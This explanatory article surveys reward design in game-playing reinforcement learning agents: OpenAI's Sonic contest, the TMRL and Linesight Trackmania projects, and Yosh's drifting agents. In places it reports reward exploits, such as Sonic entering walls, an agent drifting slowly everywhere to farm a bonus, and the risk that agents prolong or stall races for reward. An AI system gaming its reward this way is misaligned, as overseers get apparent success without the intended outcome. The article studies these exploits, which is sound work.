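OpenAI presented the behaviour as an exploit and an example of how reward functions can produce odd results. It differs from the bicycle agent's circling because Sonic got further through the level, which is what the reward was meant to encourage. A speedrunner would call it a glitch and would use it in most categories. The agent seems to have found it unaided, as OpenAI mentions no reward for entering walls. Whether it saved time has not been reported.

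### Tricks on unseen levels

A trick that works at only one wall is of little use to an agent that will never see that wall again. In the contest, the agent would have to find a new trick within 1 million timesteps, which is only 222 episodes if each runs to the time limit. The random delays also make tricks that need exact timing less dependable. If a trick requires ten actions to begin on the right frames, all ten will be on time in only about 6% of attempts.

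A level wrap could earn an agent most of the 9,000 points for distance in one move. If a zip carries Sonic past the left edge of a level, the game can treat his negative position as a very large positive one and put him at the far end. But according to the SDA Knowledge Base, a level wrap needs very specific circumstances that vary from level to level, so an agent that had memorized one would gain nothing from it on a new level. Pressing left when stuck in a wall applies more generally, although the agent still has to find a way into the wall.

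Ordinary movement techniques carry over better between levels. In Sonic 2 and the later games, Sonic can spindash, crouching and revving up before rolling away from a standstill at 8 to 12 pixels per frame. In the first game, holding right while Sonic is running faster than 6 pixels per frame slows him to 6, so a fast player lets go of the button after a steep slope. Neither OpenAI nor the leading teams report whether their agents used either technique.

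Joint training roughly doubled PPO's score on the held-back levels, which is indirect evidence that the agent learned something that applies across levels. After about 50 million timesteps, further improvement on the training levels no longer helped on the held-back ones. Nichol and colleagues interpret this as the start of overfitting, with the agent learning details specific to the training levels.

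Hand-written tricks had the same problem. *OpenAI Retro Contest Analysis* describes a contest spent mostly on adjusting JERK, which kept getting stuck at a spring on the one leaderboard level that entrants could see. Adding a spin attack got Sonic past the spring, but the program's best score over all five levels fell. A much simpler change had helped more. It kept Sonic running right at the end of a replayed attempt instead of standing still.

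### What the leading teams changed

The winning team, Dharmaraja, had six members, some of them from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The team started from joint PPO, gave the agent colour images and more button combinations, and added a reward for reaching new states. To decide whether a state was new, the program computed a perceptual hash of the screen, a short code that is the same for images that look nearly alike. The reward encouraged the agent to go left or down into an unfamiliar part of the level, even when that brought it no closer to the finish.

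Alibaba Cloud Developer's *How We Won OpenAI's Retro Contest* summarizes the team's account and includes some of the code. When Sonic moved left, the program recorded the lost points and gave the agent a reward of zero. It then gave no reward for moving right until he had made up those points, which has nearly the same effect as rewarding only new maximum progress. The team's ten actions included pressing nothing and jumping while holding left or right. OpenAI's baseline list of seven had none of these, so a baseline agent could not hold right throughout a full-height jump.

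The team also trained a specialist agent for each of the 58 known levels, with extra rewards for rings and new positions and a penalty for dying. These specialists averaged about 7,000 points, compared with 5,500 for the joint agent, which was trained on all the levels. A third agent, trained partly by imitation, reached about 7,300. The team still submitted the original joint agent for the final because, according to Alibaba Cloud Developer, it doubted that the strongest agent would be stable on unseen levels.

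It is hard to tell how much the bonus for new screens contributed, since Dharmaraja changed several things at once and beat the joint PPO baseline by only 15%. Other entrants had less success with exploration. wassname, in *world-models-sonic-pytorch*, added a curiosity reward to a more elaborate agent and scored 2,337, about what an agent gets by constantly running right and jumping. Another entrant, who came fifth on the public leaderboard, saw no noticeable improvement from curiosity. That entrant rewarded only new maximum progress on the test levels but kept the ordinary reward for joint training, because this combination worked better. The entrant thought this was probably because knowing when to turn back on one level is of little help on another.

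The runners-up relied more on tuning. The team called mistake took second place with 4,446 points by adjusting Rainbow and training from scratch on each test level. Alexandre Borghi, who competed alone as aborg, came third with 4,430, using joint PPO with extra levels from Sonic games on other consoles. OpenAI concluded that entrants could not cheat their way through the problem, because the winning methods were general, not hacks specific to the contest.

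Later researchers made levels harder to memorize. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the platform game CoinRun, names the Sonic benchmark as its most direct inspiration. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents Procgen, a collection of games in which a program generates the levels, and CoinRun was the first of them. OpenAI archived *Gym Retro*, the software behind the Sonic contest, on 29 May 2026, and it has been read-only since.

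## TMRL and Linesight: Trackmania agents rewarded along a recorded line

Trackmania's roads wind, so two open projects, TMRL and Linesight, record one drive through a track and reward the agent for how far along the recording it gets. This reference line can be slow, and the agent doesn't have to stay on it. But the line defines progress, so it strongly influences which shortcuts earn the agent more reward.

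### Time trials and checkpoints

In a Trackmania time trial, the player drives from start to finish as fast as possible and has to pass every checkpoint. Each track has target times for bronze, silver, gold and author medals, and the author medal is the hardest to earn.

Drivers can take any route between checkpoints. A driver who jumps a wall or cuts across the grass still gets a valid time, and on a track with few checkpoints such a shortcut can skip much of the course. A checkpoint is an invisible surface that registers a car passing through it from any direction. According to Trackmania Wiki's *Creating Waypoints*, the developer, Nadeo, built the finish surface in Trackmania Nations incorrectly, and a car can trigger it from underneath the road.

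### Progress along a reference line

Yann Bouteiller and Edouard Geze of Polytechnique Montréal describe a simple version of the reward in the README of TMRL, their framework for training Trackmania agents. Someone drives the track once, not necessarily well, and the program divides the recording into equally spaced points. At each step, the agent's reward is the number of points the car has passed since the last step. For the older Trackmania Nations Forever, TMRL used the car's speed as the reward. Bouteiller and Geze call this naive, because a driver may have to slow for a sharp turn to finish the track sooner.

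Linesight works on Trackmania Nations Forever and also measures progress between recorded points. Much of the detailed documentation comes from TrackMania RL, a fork, which is a separately developed copy of the code. TrackMania RL's *Custom training* explains that the program samples a point every 50 cm along a replay, and that the authors usually record the replay by driving down the centre of the road. TrackMania RL's *Configuration Guide* gives the basic reward as

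r = 0.01 × (metres gained along the line) − 0.0012 × (milliseconds elapsed)

The fork may have changed some of Linesight's original values. Under the fork's values, the agent loses 1.2 points each second, so the car has to travel at 120 metres a second (432 km/h) to gain them back. At ordinary speeds the agent loses points overall however well it drives, so it learns to lose as few as possible.

The agent looks only seven seconds ahead, a method that TrackMania RL's *Main Objects* calls a "mini-race". During training, the program picks stored moments of driving at random and treats each as part of an imaginary seven-second race. It counts any reward within that race in full and ignores everything after it.

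Over a whole race, as over a whole Mario level, the total reward for distance is the same at any speed, so only the time penalty favours driving fast. Within the agent's seven-second horizon, however, every drive loses the same 8.4 points for time, and the agent does best by covering the most ground. The time penalty makes a difference only near the finish, where crossing the line sooner stops it from accumulating.

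TrackMania RL's guide argues that an agent that drives every seven-second stretch well will drive the whole track well. This is true of most bends, but the agent has no incentive to give up progress for a trick that takes longer than seven seconds to make up the loss.

### What a cut earns

Suppose the reference line is 1,000 m long and the car drives at a steady 50 m/s. At the 400 m mark it can leave the road, drive 75 m across the grass and rejoin the line at 600 m. The cut takes 1.5 seconds, while the same section by road takes 4 seconds.

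The agent's reward for this depends on how the program updates the car's position on the line. The program could reward the whole 200 m jump. It could search for the car's next point only a short way ahead, say 50 m, in which case it would never detect that the car had reached the 600 m mark. Or it could give no reward for the skipped ground and resume rewarding progress when the car rejoined the line. The table applies the reward above to each case.

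| Choice and rule | Metres credited in the 7 seconds after the 400 m mark | Points for those metres | Points for the whole race, including time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the road | 350 | 3.5 | −14 |
| Cut, whole jump credited | 475 | 4.75 | −11 |
| Cut, search limited to 50 m | 0 | 0 | −8, stopped after 10 seconds |
| Cut, skipped ground unpaid | 275 | 2.75 | −13 |

An agent with a seven-second horizon takes the cut only if the program gives it points for the skipped ground. Without those points, the agent would lose 0.75 points over seven seconds by taking the cut, so it stays on the road. Over the whole race, the cut would still gain it 1 point, because the 2.5 seconds saved are worth 3 points and the missing 200 m only 2.

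The −8 in the table comes from a rule in the guide that stops a race when the car passes no new point for two seconds. A stopped race collects fewer time penalties than a finished one, so an agent that only added up its rewards would score highest by getting stuck. To prevent this, the code described in *Main Objects* stores how many steps remained until the finish at each moment and sets that number to infinity if the race stopped early. The agent therefore doesn't learn that getting stuck ends the time penalties.

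### How far the car may stray

TrackMania RL gives the maximum allowed distance from the line as 90 m, on roads that are 16 to 32 m wide. The setting is named road_width, so the limit may actually be 45 m on either side. The difference would matter in the example if the skipped stretch were a U-shaped bend with its ends 75 m apart. The far end of the bend would be about 79 m from the cut, which is within a 90 m limit but outside a 45 m one.

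Two other rules restrict cuts. By default, the program ties progress along the line to the game's real checkpoints, so missing one should not increase the reward. The two-second rule also ends any attempt in which the car spends too long away from the points, even if the cut would save a lot of time. The guide doesn't give a maximum distance that the program will credit in one jump.

TMRL's README gives no maximum either. If the program counts every point up to the car's new position as passed, a cut earns the full reward for the stretch sooner, so discounting makes it worth more than following the road. If the program counts only the points the car drives past, the cut loses 200 m of reward.

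The recorded drive can also include a shortcut. TrackMania RL recommends putting the driver's name in the reference file when the line follows a known player's run instead of the centre of the road. An agent trained on a line through a shortcut would earn points for every metre of it, so the agent would get the route from its creator, even if it learned the steering itself.

### TMRL in real time

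TMRL trains its agent in Trackmania (2020) in real time, without pausing the game while the agent computes its next action. The agent receives either camera images or 19 distances, measured in screen pixels, from a point just in front of the car to the edges of the road. Distances need much less processing than images, but they work only on flat tracks with visible borders. The agent learns with SAC, which can reuse stored driving data. TMRL describes this as an important advantage because real-time play supplies so little data.

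An agent's inputs affect how it drives. Bouteiller and Geze trained one agent on a single set of distances and another on the four most recent sets, and gave both the car's speed. The first agent learned to drive at a constant speed. The second was slightly faster because it learned to brake before a sharp turn, pass close to the inside of the bend and accelerate out of it, without being rewarded for braking or taught a racing line.

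TMRL is best known for a race on the French show *Underscore_*, which its agent lost to professional players after 200 hours of training with the distance readings. Hall of Dreams quotes the makers as saying that they had expected to lose, and that the agent averaged about 45.5 seconds on their test track, while their target for superhuman driving was about 32 seconds.

The Slovenian programmer AndrejGobeX extended TMRL and compared SAC with PPO and TD3 on three tracks. SAC was the fastest on every track but still 4 to 13% slower than AndrejGobeX's own best times, so the algorithm was probably not the main problem.

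### Seeing further down the road

In *Improving Trackmania Reinforcement Learning Performance* (2023), Neinders, then a student at the University of Twente, attributed TMRL's slow times to its limited view of the track. The paper compared TMRL with Sophy, the Sony agent that had beaten top human players at the racing game Gran Turismo Sport. Both used SAC and a reward for progress, but Sophy received the shape of the next six seconds of road, while TMRL's distance readings stopped at the first wall. TMRL's agent could detect an upcoming bend but not the road beyond it, and it stayed cautiously near the middle of the road.

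Neinders drove the test track once, worked out the positions of its walls from the distance readings, and fitted smooth curves through those positions. The new agent received the next 15 points of this map, rotated to match the car's direction. It made 20 decisions a second and got no reward when it made no progress.

| Driver on TMRL's test track | Fastest time, seconds |
|---|---|
| TMRL's agent | 44.631 |
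| Average human | 38.748 |
| Neinders's agent | 35.465 |
| Best human | 33.798 |

The new agent placed seventh among 60 human players, many of whom had answered a Reddit request to try to beat it. Hall of Dreams lists slower times than the thesis, 38.402 seconds for the agent and 34.308 for the best human, and dates the work to February 2023. The thesis includes times from March or later, so the Hall of Dreams figures probably come from an earlier stage of the project.

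Besides adding the map, Neinders told the agent its acceleration, gear, engine speed and steering angle, and whether its tyres were slipping, and fixed several bugs in TMRL. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of seeing further ahead. But the agent clearly took wider, smoother lines through the bends, as a driver who knows the next turn would.

Neinders attributes much of the remaining gap to the agent's failure to use the neoslide, a drift that gets a car round slow, sharp turns faster than normal steering. The test track has many such turns. The agent reached its best time after about 50 hours and only became more consistent over the next 43, so more training of the same kind seemed unlikely to produce the slide. The reward did not encourage the agent to practise it.

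Hall of Dreams also points out that players can take a shortcut on the test track, but disregards shortcuts when comparing the times. The thesis doesn't mention shortcuts, and neither agent is known to have taken one.

### PedroAI and many tracks

TMRL's agent and Neinders's agent each trained on the track where they were tested. PedroAI wanted an agent that could drive any track, including ones it had practised very little. His program used deep Q-learning, with three copies of the agent driving while a fourth process learned from their experience. The copies made ten attempts at each track before moving on to new ones, and the cycle began again after several hundred tracks.

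After 169 days of training, the agent had finished all 100 tracks in the white and blue difficulty levels of the official seasons from 2020 to 2022. According to Hall of Dreams, its best runs earned 11 author medals and another 49 gold medals. However, its average run was slower than the bronze time on almost every track, and the agent had stopped improving on most tracks.

PedroAI also used a human drive as a reference, but rewarded the agent for its speed in the direction of that drive, with a bonus for finishing. The speed reward can never exceed the car's actual speed, however much road the car skips. In the example of the 75 m cut, the car earns no more by crossing the grass than by staying on the road, and probably less, because the cut runs at an angle to the road. Only the finishing bonus, which arrives 2.5 seconds sooner, favours the shortcut.

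Like the Sonic agents, PedroAI's agent had little practice at any one obstacle, and it learned general driving much better than the tricks of a particular course.

### Linesight's agent

Linesight trains on one track at a time, with much more practice. Its network receives a 160 by 120 pixel greyscale image from the driver's view. In TrackMania RL's version, it also receives the positions of 40 upcoming points on the reference line, spaced 10 m apart, so it has the course for about 400 m ahead. Hall of Dreams, however, describes the network as having no preprogrammed knowledge of the track's shape. Other inputs include the car's last five actions and the surface under each wheel.

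The learning algorithm is an implicit quantile network (IQN), a relative of DQN that estimates a range of possible rewards for each action instead of only the average. For example, it might estimate the value that the result will fall below one time in ten. The range can represent a slide that usually gains time but sometimes ends in a wall. In TrackMania RL's guide, the agent gets 32 of these estimates for each action as it drives and picks the action with the highest average. IQN gives the network more to learn from, but because the agent chooses by average, IQN does not by itself make it prefer risks.

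In TrackMania RL's default settings, the agent starts training by driving completely at random. Random actions fall to 10% of the total after 300,000 decisions and 3% after 3 million, which is less than two days of game time at 20 decisions a second. After that, the agent makes a random choice only about once every 1.7 seconds, although a small amount of noise in some of its other decisions adds variety. It therefore has few chances to find a trick that needs several unusual inputs in a row.

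### TMInterface and faster practice

Linesight can provide so much practice by speeding up the game through TMInterface. The game calculates its physics in 10-millisecond steps, and TrackMania RL's agent chooses a new action every fifth step at any game speed. TrackMania RL warns that running the game too fast may disrupt the physics.

Linesight's agent fit thirty days of driving into 80 hours. At 20 decisions a second, that is roughly 52 million decisions, compared with about 7 million for Neinders's agent in 93 hours. Linesight can also run several copies of the game, and its installation guide recommends the lowest resolution and low graphics quality. The guide notes that simpler graphics speed up training, but better images improve the trained agent.

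The speed setting can overstate how fast the game actually runs. In one TrackMania RL experiment, eight copies of the game, each set to run at 80 times normal speed, produced about 51 million training steps in 9.7 hours. If each step is one decision, this comes to 708 hours of driving, or about nine times normal speed for each copy, evidently because the computer couldn't keep up with the setting. The experiment still produced almost as much driving in ten hours as Linesight's agent had in 80.

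### Hockolicious and the official records

Linesight's first major target was ESL-Hockolicious, a 2008 track that takes about a minute to drive and is among the most contested in the game. It combines slow, technical turns with jumps. After 80 hours, the agent finished in 54.06 seconds, which would have tied for 20th place in the no-shortcut ranking, according to Hall of Dreams. Human players had taken six years to reach that time.

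The separate ranking means that players know at least one shortcut on the track that the agent didn't use. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the agent never found the shortcut or the reward discouraged taking it. With a line down the middle of the road, a shortcut that stayed close to the line could earn the full reward, but one that left the line for more than two seconds would end the attempt.

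The agent has since become much faster. Linesight reports that it beat ten of twelve prestigious world records on official campaign tracks. The project's page does not name the two records it missed or explain the misses. Each miss could be due to a trick whose benefit takes longer to appear, a rare movement technique or too little training, but there is no way to tell which without the tracks and times.

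The agent beat ten records, which is strong evidence that rewarding progress along a line, seven seconds at a time, can produce driving at the highest level. It does not show that the agent discovered the routes itself. If someone recorded the reference line along the record holder's route, the agent only had to learn to drive that route faster.

### Slides found and slides rewarded

The video of the Hockolicious run is titled *Trackmania AI Learns To Drift and Beat Pros?*, so the agent evidently learned some form of drifting. Whether it did so unaided depends on a group of optional rewards. TrackMania RL lists four:

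- a speedslide bonus, for sliding on tarmac at a good angle for gaining speed
- a neoslide bonus, for moving sideways at 2 metres a second or more
- a "kamikaze" bonus, for behaviour such as accelerating without steering when not all the wheels are on the ground
- a bonus for staying close to the reference line

All four are zero by default. The speedslide and neoslide bonuses are also zero in the configuration described in the fork as following Linesight's own recipe. So the agent probably learned to drift on Hockolicious without a bonus for it, but the rewards used for that run and for the official records have not been reported.

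TrackMania RL's *Engineered rewards (speedslide, neoslide)* tests whether the bonuses help on A01, the first track of Trackmania Nations Forever. The human record there was 23.79 seconds before Yosh's agent beat it, according to Dexerto's *YouTuber uses AI to shatter Trackmania’s untouchable record*. One agent received only the basic reward, while the other could also earn up to 0.01 points per step for each kind of slide. After four hours, the best time was 24.53 seconds without bonuses and 24.94 with them. The agent with bonuses also took 19 minutes to finish its first test race, compared with 8 for the other.

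This is only one run of each kind, so chance may explain some of the difference. But there is good reason to expect a permanent bonus to slow an agent down, since it rewards sliding even where sliding loses time. Hall of Dreams says that a speedslide cannot gain time below a speed of 400, and that the A01 record needs two speedslides that are barely possible. An agent that slides anywhere else on the track for the bonus is likely to lose time. Yosh avoided this by removing his drift reward once the agent had learned the technique.

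Larger slide bonuses hurt performance more. TrackMania RL gave an already trained agent up to 0.1 points per step for each kind of slide, and the agent did not finish a single test race in almost four hours of further training. At 20 steps a second, constant neosliding at that rate would earn 2 points a second, more than the 1.2 points the agent loses each second, so it would gain by making the race last longer. TrackMania RL doesn't describe what the car did instead of finishing.

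With the bonuses back at 0.01, an agent that started from the same trained network kept its best time of 24.52 seconds but did not improve on it. Raising only the bonus for the speedslide, a fast technique, to 0.05 increased the share of test races the agent finished from 77% to 86%, but its near-best runs became slower.

In TrackMania RL's *Experiment*, an agent that received slide bonuses partway through a longer training run reached 24.150 seconds on A01, compared with 24.510 for an agent with Linesight-style settings and no slide bonuses. The faster agent also had a different network, smaller images, a reward for gaining speed and far more exploratory races for each test race. It was already ahead after the same number of steps, so the extra training alone doesn't explain its lead. But because the agents differed in so many ways, the result can't show that the temporary bonuses helped.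 Both agents were slower than the human record.

### Why the runs count as tool-assisted

Linesight labels all its runs as tool-assisted and tells users not to submit them to the official leaderboards. The agent sends its inputs to the game through TMInterface, whereas a person setting a human record must drive in real time without such a tool.

Trackmania players have good reason to enforce this separation. PC Gamer's *Cheating allegations catch up with some of Trackmania's fastest drivers* covers an investigation into records allegedly set in a slowed-down game. One of the accused drivers admitted to setting some of his times at 40 to 80% of normal speed. At half speed, a driver has twice as long to react to each bend and can make inputs that would be very difficult at full speed.

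Tool-assisted runs have their own leaderboards. The TASVideos forum post *Trackmania Nations/United are now internally TASable*, which announced TMInterface, explains that a Trackmania replay contains only the driver's inputs and that the game always responds to them in the same way. An agent therefore needs to get a run right only once, and anyone can then play it back exactly. Its typical run can be much worse than its best. In TrackMania RL's experiment without slide bonuses, the agent with a best time of 24.53 seconds on A01 finished only 63% of its test races. A human who crashed on a third of attempts could also set a record, but would have to drive the successful run by hand.

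The label also doesn't show how a run compares with human skill. Linesight's agent chooses each action from what it observes at that moment, as a human driver does, whereas the makers of most tool-assisted runs plan them frame by frame. Unlike a human driver, the agent has an exact record of the surface under each wheel and presses the keys without delay. TMRL's agent is closer to a human player because it plays in real time from the screen and the car's speed, but it was much slower.

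### Forks and newer projects

TrackMania RL keeps IQN as its default algorithm but adds several others, including PPO and a method that compares pairs of drives and trains the agent to prefer the better one. By default, the online version of this method compares the drives with the highest and lowest total reward and treats the higher-scoring one as better. Those totals still depend on the reference-line reward, so the method would not favor a drive for taking a shortcut that the reward failed to credit. The project's *Getting started* setup is preconfigured for Hockolicious, so a newcomer can repeat Linesight's original task before trying another track.

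TMRL has also led to a newer, similarly named library, TrackmaniaRL, which reached version 1.3.0 in October 2026. It trains agents in Trackmania (2020) with SAC, PPO, IQN and other algorithms. It also lets several computers drive for a single learner, which partly makes up for the game running only in real time. A separate Linux version can run without the Windows game, but only on certain maps.

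An agent that had trained for about 12 hours drove the library's demonstration lap, with a filter designed for that track limiting the actions it could choose. Such a filter can keep an agent from choosing bad inputs, but it can also rule out a trick that needs an unusual input. TrackmaniaRL states that the lap is not a benchmark of unassisted driving or evidence that the agent could drive other tracks.

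The open training environment trackmania-gym, which uses TMInterface, recommends a consumer graphics card with at least 12 GB of memory. Its makers trained agents with PPO on a computer with 32 GB of RAM and used 64 GB for algorithms that store past driving. Cogito NTNU's *DeepTactics Trackmania*, a student project with IQN and DQN agents, aims eventually to outperform human players but does not list any times. A student group with a good gaming PC can now build a Trackmania agent, but few of the newer projects have published enough about their runs to show which tricks their agents use.

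## Yosh's Trackmania agents: a taught drift and the A01 record

Linesight's agent probably learned to drift without a special reward. Yosh, a Trackmania player who posts videos of his experiments, had to give his agents more help. In 2023 he taught one to drift by adding a reward for sliding and later removing it. In 2025 he trained an agent on the track A01, wrote code to handle part of the drifting, and ran a separate search for tricks the agent had missed.

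### From random inputs to reinforcement learning

Yosh's first program used random inputs and did not learn. According to Hall of Dreams, he used it in May 2020 to send 3,000 cars around a custom obstacle course, mainly to test whether a program could control the game. A month later he released his first video of a car driven by a small neural network.

Hackaday's *AI Learns to Drive Trackmania* (2021) reports that Yosh then experimented with supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, before switching to a genetic algorithm. Each network received the car's distances from the track walls and controlled the steering and accelerator. He started with 100 networks and bred from those that got furthest in 13 seconds. Once the cars could take the first few corners, he selected them by how quickly they reached each checkpoint instead.

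He needed the second criterion because the first covered only part of the track. Trabadia, a skilled human player, took 19.63 seconds to finish, so a network could win the 13-second test without reaching the last corners. After 100 generations, the best network finished in 23.48 seconds, about 20% slower than Trabadia.

If every generation had 100 cars and each drove for 13 to 25 seconds, the experiment totalled 36 to 69 hours of driving. That is not much less than Neinders's agent had, but a genetic algorithm learns little from each drive because it reduces the drive to one or a few numbers, while reinforcement learning can learn from every moment. According to Yosh's video description, reposted in AIPressRoom's *A.I. Learns to Drive From Scratch in Trackmania*, his next agent used deep Q-learning and connected to the game through TMInterface. He later also tried SAC.

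His first agents had no brake. He had still not added one when he began the project that made him well known.

### Learning to beat Yosh

When Yosh published that project in 2023, he had played Trackmania for 17 years and spent three years trying to train an agent that could beat him. According to Tutorials with Oguz's *Training an Unbeatable AI in Trackmania* (2023), he built three maps for the project, all without slopes. The simplest was a winding road with gentle curves.

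On this road, the agent received the car's speed, acceleration and distance from the walls, among other inputs. The Autopian's *How A YouTuber Spent Years Teaching AI How To Beat Him* describes a reward for things such as maintaining speed and completing more of the course. The agent learned to complete the course but kept hitting the walls, and more training did not stop this.

Shaw (2023), in *This AI-Driven Trackmania Bot Can't Be Beat*, attributes the crashes to short-term reward. Suppose entering a bend at full speed earns the car 2 extra points over the next second, but it then hits the wall about three seconds later and loses 6 points. If the agent discounts reward so heavily that a point three seconds away counts for only 0.3, the crash counts as a loss of 1.8 points, which is less than the 2 points gained, so the agent still enters the bend at full speed.

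Hitting a wall can sometimes save time in Trackmania. The player's guide *Get Pro in Trackmania Nations* recommends a "wallbang" for some U-turns, where a car that arrives too fast loses less time by hitting the barrier than by braking for a long while. An agent without a brake has even more reason to do this. On Yosh's road, though, the agent lost time in collisions and became faster when it stopped hitting the walls.

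Yosh needed many adjustments to get there. GamesRadar+'s *It took 3 years to build an "unbeatable" racing AI* quotes him comparing himself to his agent, because he was also working by trial and error. He guessed what to fix, trained again, and usually found no improvement. After so many revisions, it is hard to tell how much of the agent's driving style came from the reward and how much from training.

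Shaw also writes that Yosh began by having the agent "shadow his personal best". Yosh more likely used a recording of that run for comparison than to teach the agent his racing line, because The Autopian describes an agent that started with no knowledge of the track and drove almost at random.

The agent eventually beat Yosh's time and kept improving. It consistently passed very close to the inside of each bend, which Yosh could not do for a whole run.

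### A maze without walls

The harder map was a large maze of right-angle turns with drops at the sides of the road. Distances to walls were little help because the road had none, so Yosh gave the agent information about the track ahead. He also gave it the car's pitch and roll, and which wheels were touching the ground, so it could detect when the car was starting to tip over an edge.

He also had the program start the car at random positions all over the map so that the agent would not concentrate on the first few turns. This makes a big difference on a road without walls. If an agent has a 10% chance of falling off at each turn and always starts at the beginning, it reaches the twentieth turn in about 12% of its attempts and the fortieth in about 1.5%. It would get dozens of times more practice at the opening than at the end of the maze, whereas random starts let it practise every part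 from the first day.

Yosh's random starts did not single out any trick, so they count as a general aid and not as teaching.

After 35 hours of training, the agent beat Yosh on the maze, where he had been driving without the brake to keep the contest fair. He then allowed himself to brake and drift, and set a time about nine seconds faster. The agent beat that too, still without a brake. GamesRadar+ says this happened almost instantly, whereas The Autopian says it happened after around 100 hours of training.

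While braking was banned, the agent couldn't use the drift that human players use on such corners, which requires the brake. It still won because it drove more precisely. If the maze had 100 turns, the agent could gain nine seconds by saving less than a tenth of a second at each, and a human driver is bound to make some small mistakes over that distance. GamesRadar+ reports that the agent also beat Yosh on much shorter versions of the maze, so endurance was not its only advantage.

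Yosh also varied the road surface, added obstacles and altered the car's physics. The Autopian cautions that an agent trained on one course may not cope with another, and the agents behind both of Yosh's best-known results raced on the maps they had trained on.

### How a neoslide works

Drifting slows most cars in the TrackMania series, but not the Stadium Car in Trackmania Nations Forever. According to Nadeo Wiki's *Stadium Car*, drifting helps it make tighter turns and keep its speed, and players call the competitive technique neosliding. Hall of Dreams considers neosliding essential on tech maps, which have many sharp corners that drivers take well below top speed.

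Hall of Dreams gives the inputs for a neoslide to the left as follows, and a slide to the right mirrors them:

1. Steer fully left.
2. Release the steering for a split second.
3. Press the brake and steer left again, holding both.

*Get Pro in Trackmania Nations* gives much the same sequence, but the player brakes at the moment of releasing the steering key, while the car is travelling straight ahead, and then steers again while still braking. In Nadeo Wiki's version, which has no release, the player holds full lock until the car leans and then brakes. The timing is evidently somewhat flexible. Hall of Dreams says a human can learn the slide without much difficulty once somebody explains it.

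No one can explain the neoslide to an agent. Yosh's agent had almost certainly performed neoslides by chance, but it did not learn the technique because, as Hall of Dreams points out, a bad neoslide is worse than none.

Suppose, for illustration, that a clean neoslide at a sharp bend saves 0.3 seconds compared with ordinary steering and a botched one loses 0.5. The slide then saves time on average only if the agent gets it right in more than five attempts out of eight. A beginner that gets it right once in twenty loses an average of 0.46 seconds per attempt. Training therefore makes the agent less likely to slide, and it stops trying long before it has practised enough to succeed.

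The same may have happened to Neinders's agent, which never learned the neoslide either.

### A bonus that Yosh took away

When Yosh finally gave the agent a brake, he also began rewarding it heavily for drifting, at first for any kind of drift. PC Gamer's *One man's years-long quest to train an 'unbeatable' Trackmania AI* reports that the agent found a way to drift constantly at low speed, which earned plenty of reward but got it round the track slowly. Yosh fixed this reward exploit by giving the bonus only above a certain speed.

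The minimum speed made the agent drift fast but not in the right places. The Autopian describes the car snaking from side to side down the straights to collect the bonus. Yosh let the agent keep sliding whether or not it helped, then removed the bonus once the agent had mastered the technique.

Hall of Dreams calls this the training wheels technique. At first the agent kept sliding everywhere, as it had learned to do. With more training on the changed reward, it gradually came to slide only where it helped.

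The invented numbers from the previous example help explain why the order matters. Suppose that a clean slide on a straight loses 0.1 seconds, a botched one loses 0.5 as before, and the bonus is worth 0.6 seconds whether the slide is clean or botched. With practice, the agent's success rate rises from 5% to 90%.

| Stage of training | Average value of a slide at a sharp bend, seconds | Average value of a slide on a straight, seconds |
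|---|---|---|
| First attempts, no bonus | −0.46 | −0.48 |
| First attempts, with bonus | +0.14 | +0.12 |
| After practice, with bonus | +0.82 | +0.46 |
| After practice, bonus removed | +0.22 | −0.14 |

A beginner has no reason to slide without the bonus, which makes the agent slide everywhere and so get the practice it needs. After Yosh removes the bonus, the agent gains from sliding only at the bend, and it can learn by itself where to slide. He must not remove the bonus too early, however. At a success rate of 50%, a slide at the bend still loses 0.1 seconds on average, so the agent would unlearn it.

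Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem does not guarantee that a permanent bonus for sliding leaves the best policy unchanged. Yosh removed the bonus, which restored the original reward and therefore the original best policy. The bonus affected only the policy the agent started from when it resumed training on the original reward. This probably explains why a temporary bonus worked for Yosh while the permanent ones in TrackMania RL's tests mostly slowed the agent down.

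Yosh clearly taught the agent the neoslide. He knew the technique, added the brake so that the agent could perform it, and rewarded it specifically. But he did not mark the bends where it was worth using. The agent learned that from the ordinary reward, and knowing where to use the neoslide is a substantial part of the skill.

Hall of Dreams concludes more broadly that expert knowledge is nearly impossible to write into a network by hand but easy to write into a reward. However, a creator can reward a slide only if players have already discovered it, so this method can't lead an agent to a trick that nobody knows.

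### Shortcuts on all three maps

Yosh called his agent unbeatable because he could not beat it on any of the three maps. None of the maps had checkpoints, so a car could take any path to the finish. Hall of Dreams reports that players quickly found shortcuts on all three.

The agent had followed the road throughout. Hall of Dreams does not describe the shortcuts or explain why the agent missed them, but the set-up suggests several reasons.

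The most likely is the reward. The press accounts describe it only loosely, as a reward for keeping up speed and completing more of the course. A reward for progress, like Linesight's, would favour a shortcut only if the program counted the skipped ground as progress. A reward for speed, like that of PedroAI's agent, would not favour a shortcut at all. Only a reward for finishing early would clearly favour one.

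The agent's inputs may also have played a part. Wall distances and the shape of the track ahead describe the road the car is on. If two stretches of the maze run side by side with a gap between them, and the second comes half a minute later on the course, a human player can see both on the screen, but the agent's inputs would not show the second. With enough training on one map, an agent could still learn that turning off the road at a certain point saves time, without any information about what lies beyond, but it would first have to find the shortcut by chance.

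That is unlikely on a road with drops on both sides. Nearly every car that leaves such a road falls, so the agent learns early to keep away from the edge. Yosh had added several inputs to help it do so. To jump a gap, the agent would need the right speed and angle at a place it had learned to avoid. As with the neoslide, a poor attempt earns less reward than no attempt. The random starting positions would have put the car near each possible jump more often, but the agent would still have had to drive off the edge on purpose.

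It is unclear from the published accounts whether Yosh's program also ended an attempt as soon as the car left the road. If it did, the agent could not have learned the shortcuts, however long it trained. One could test this by starting the agent just before a known shortcut and rewarding it only for its finishing time. If it learned the shortcut from there, the actions and inputs were sufficient, and the cause was the original reward or the lack of exploration.

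Yosh could have found the shortcuts himself before training, but they did not matter for comparing the agent with his own driving along the road. For a speedrun, however, the agent's time was not the one to beat on any of the maps.

### Wirtual's ten hours

The professional Trackmania commentator Wirtual set out to beat the agent without a shortcut on the simplest of the three maps, where the agent's best time was 29.00 seconds. Wirtual, who had by then spent over 10,000 hours on the game, took more than ten hours to drive a 28.98.

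The margin of 0.02 seconds is only two steps of the game's physics, but neither the agent nor Wirtual was close to the limit of the track. The next day Linesight announced a time about half a second faster than either.

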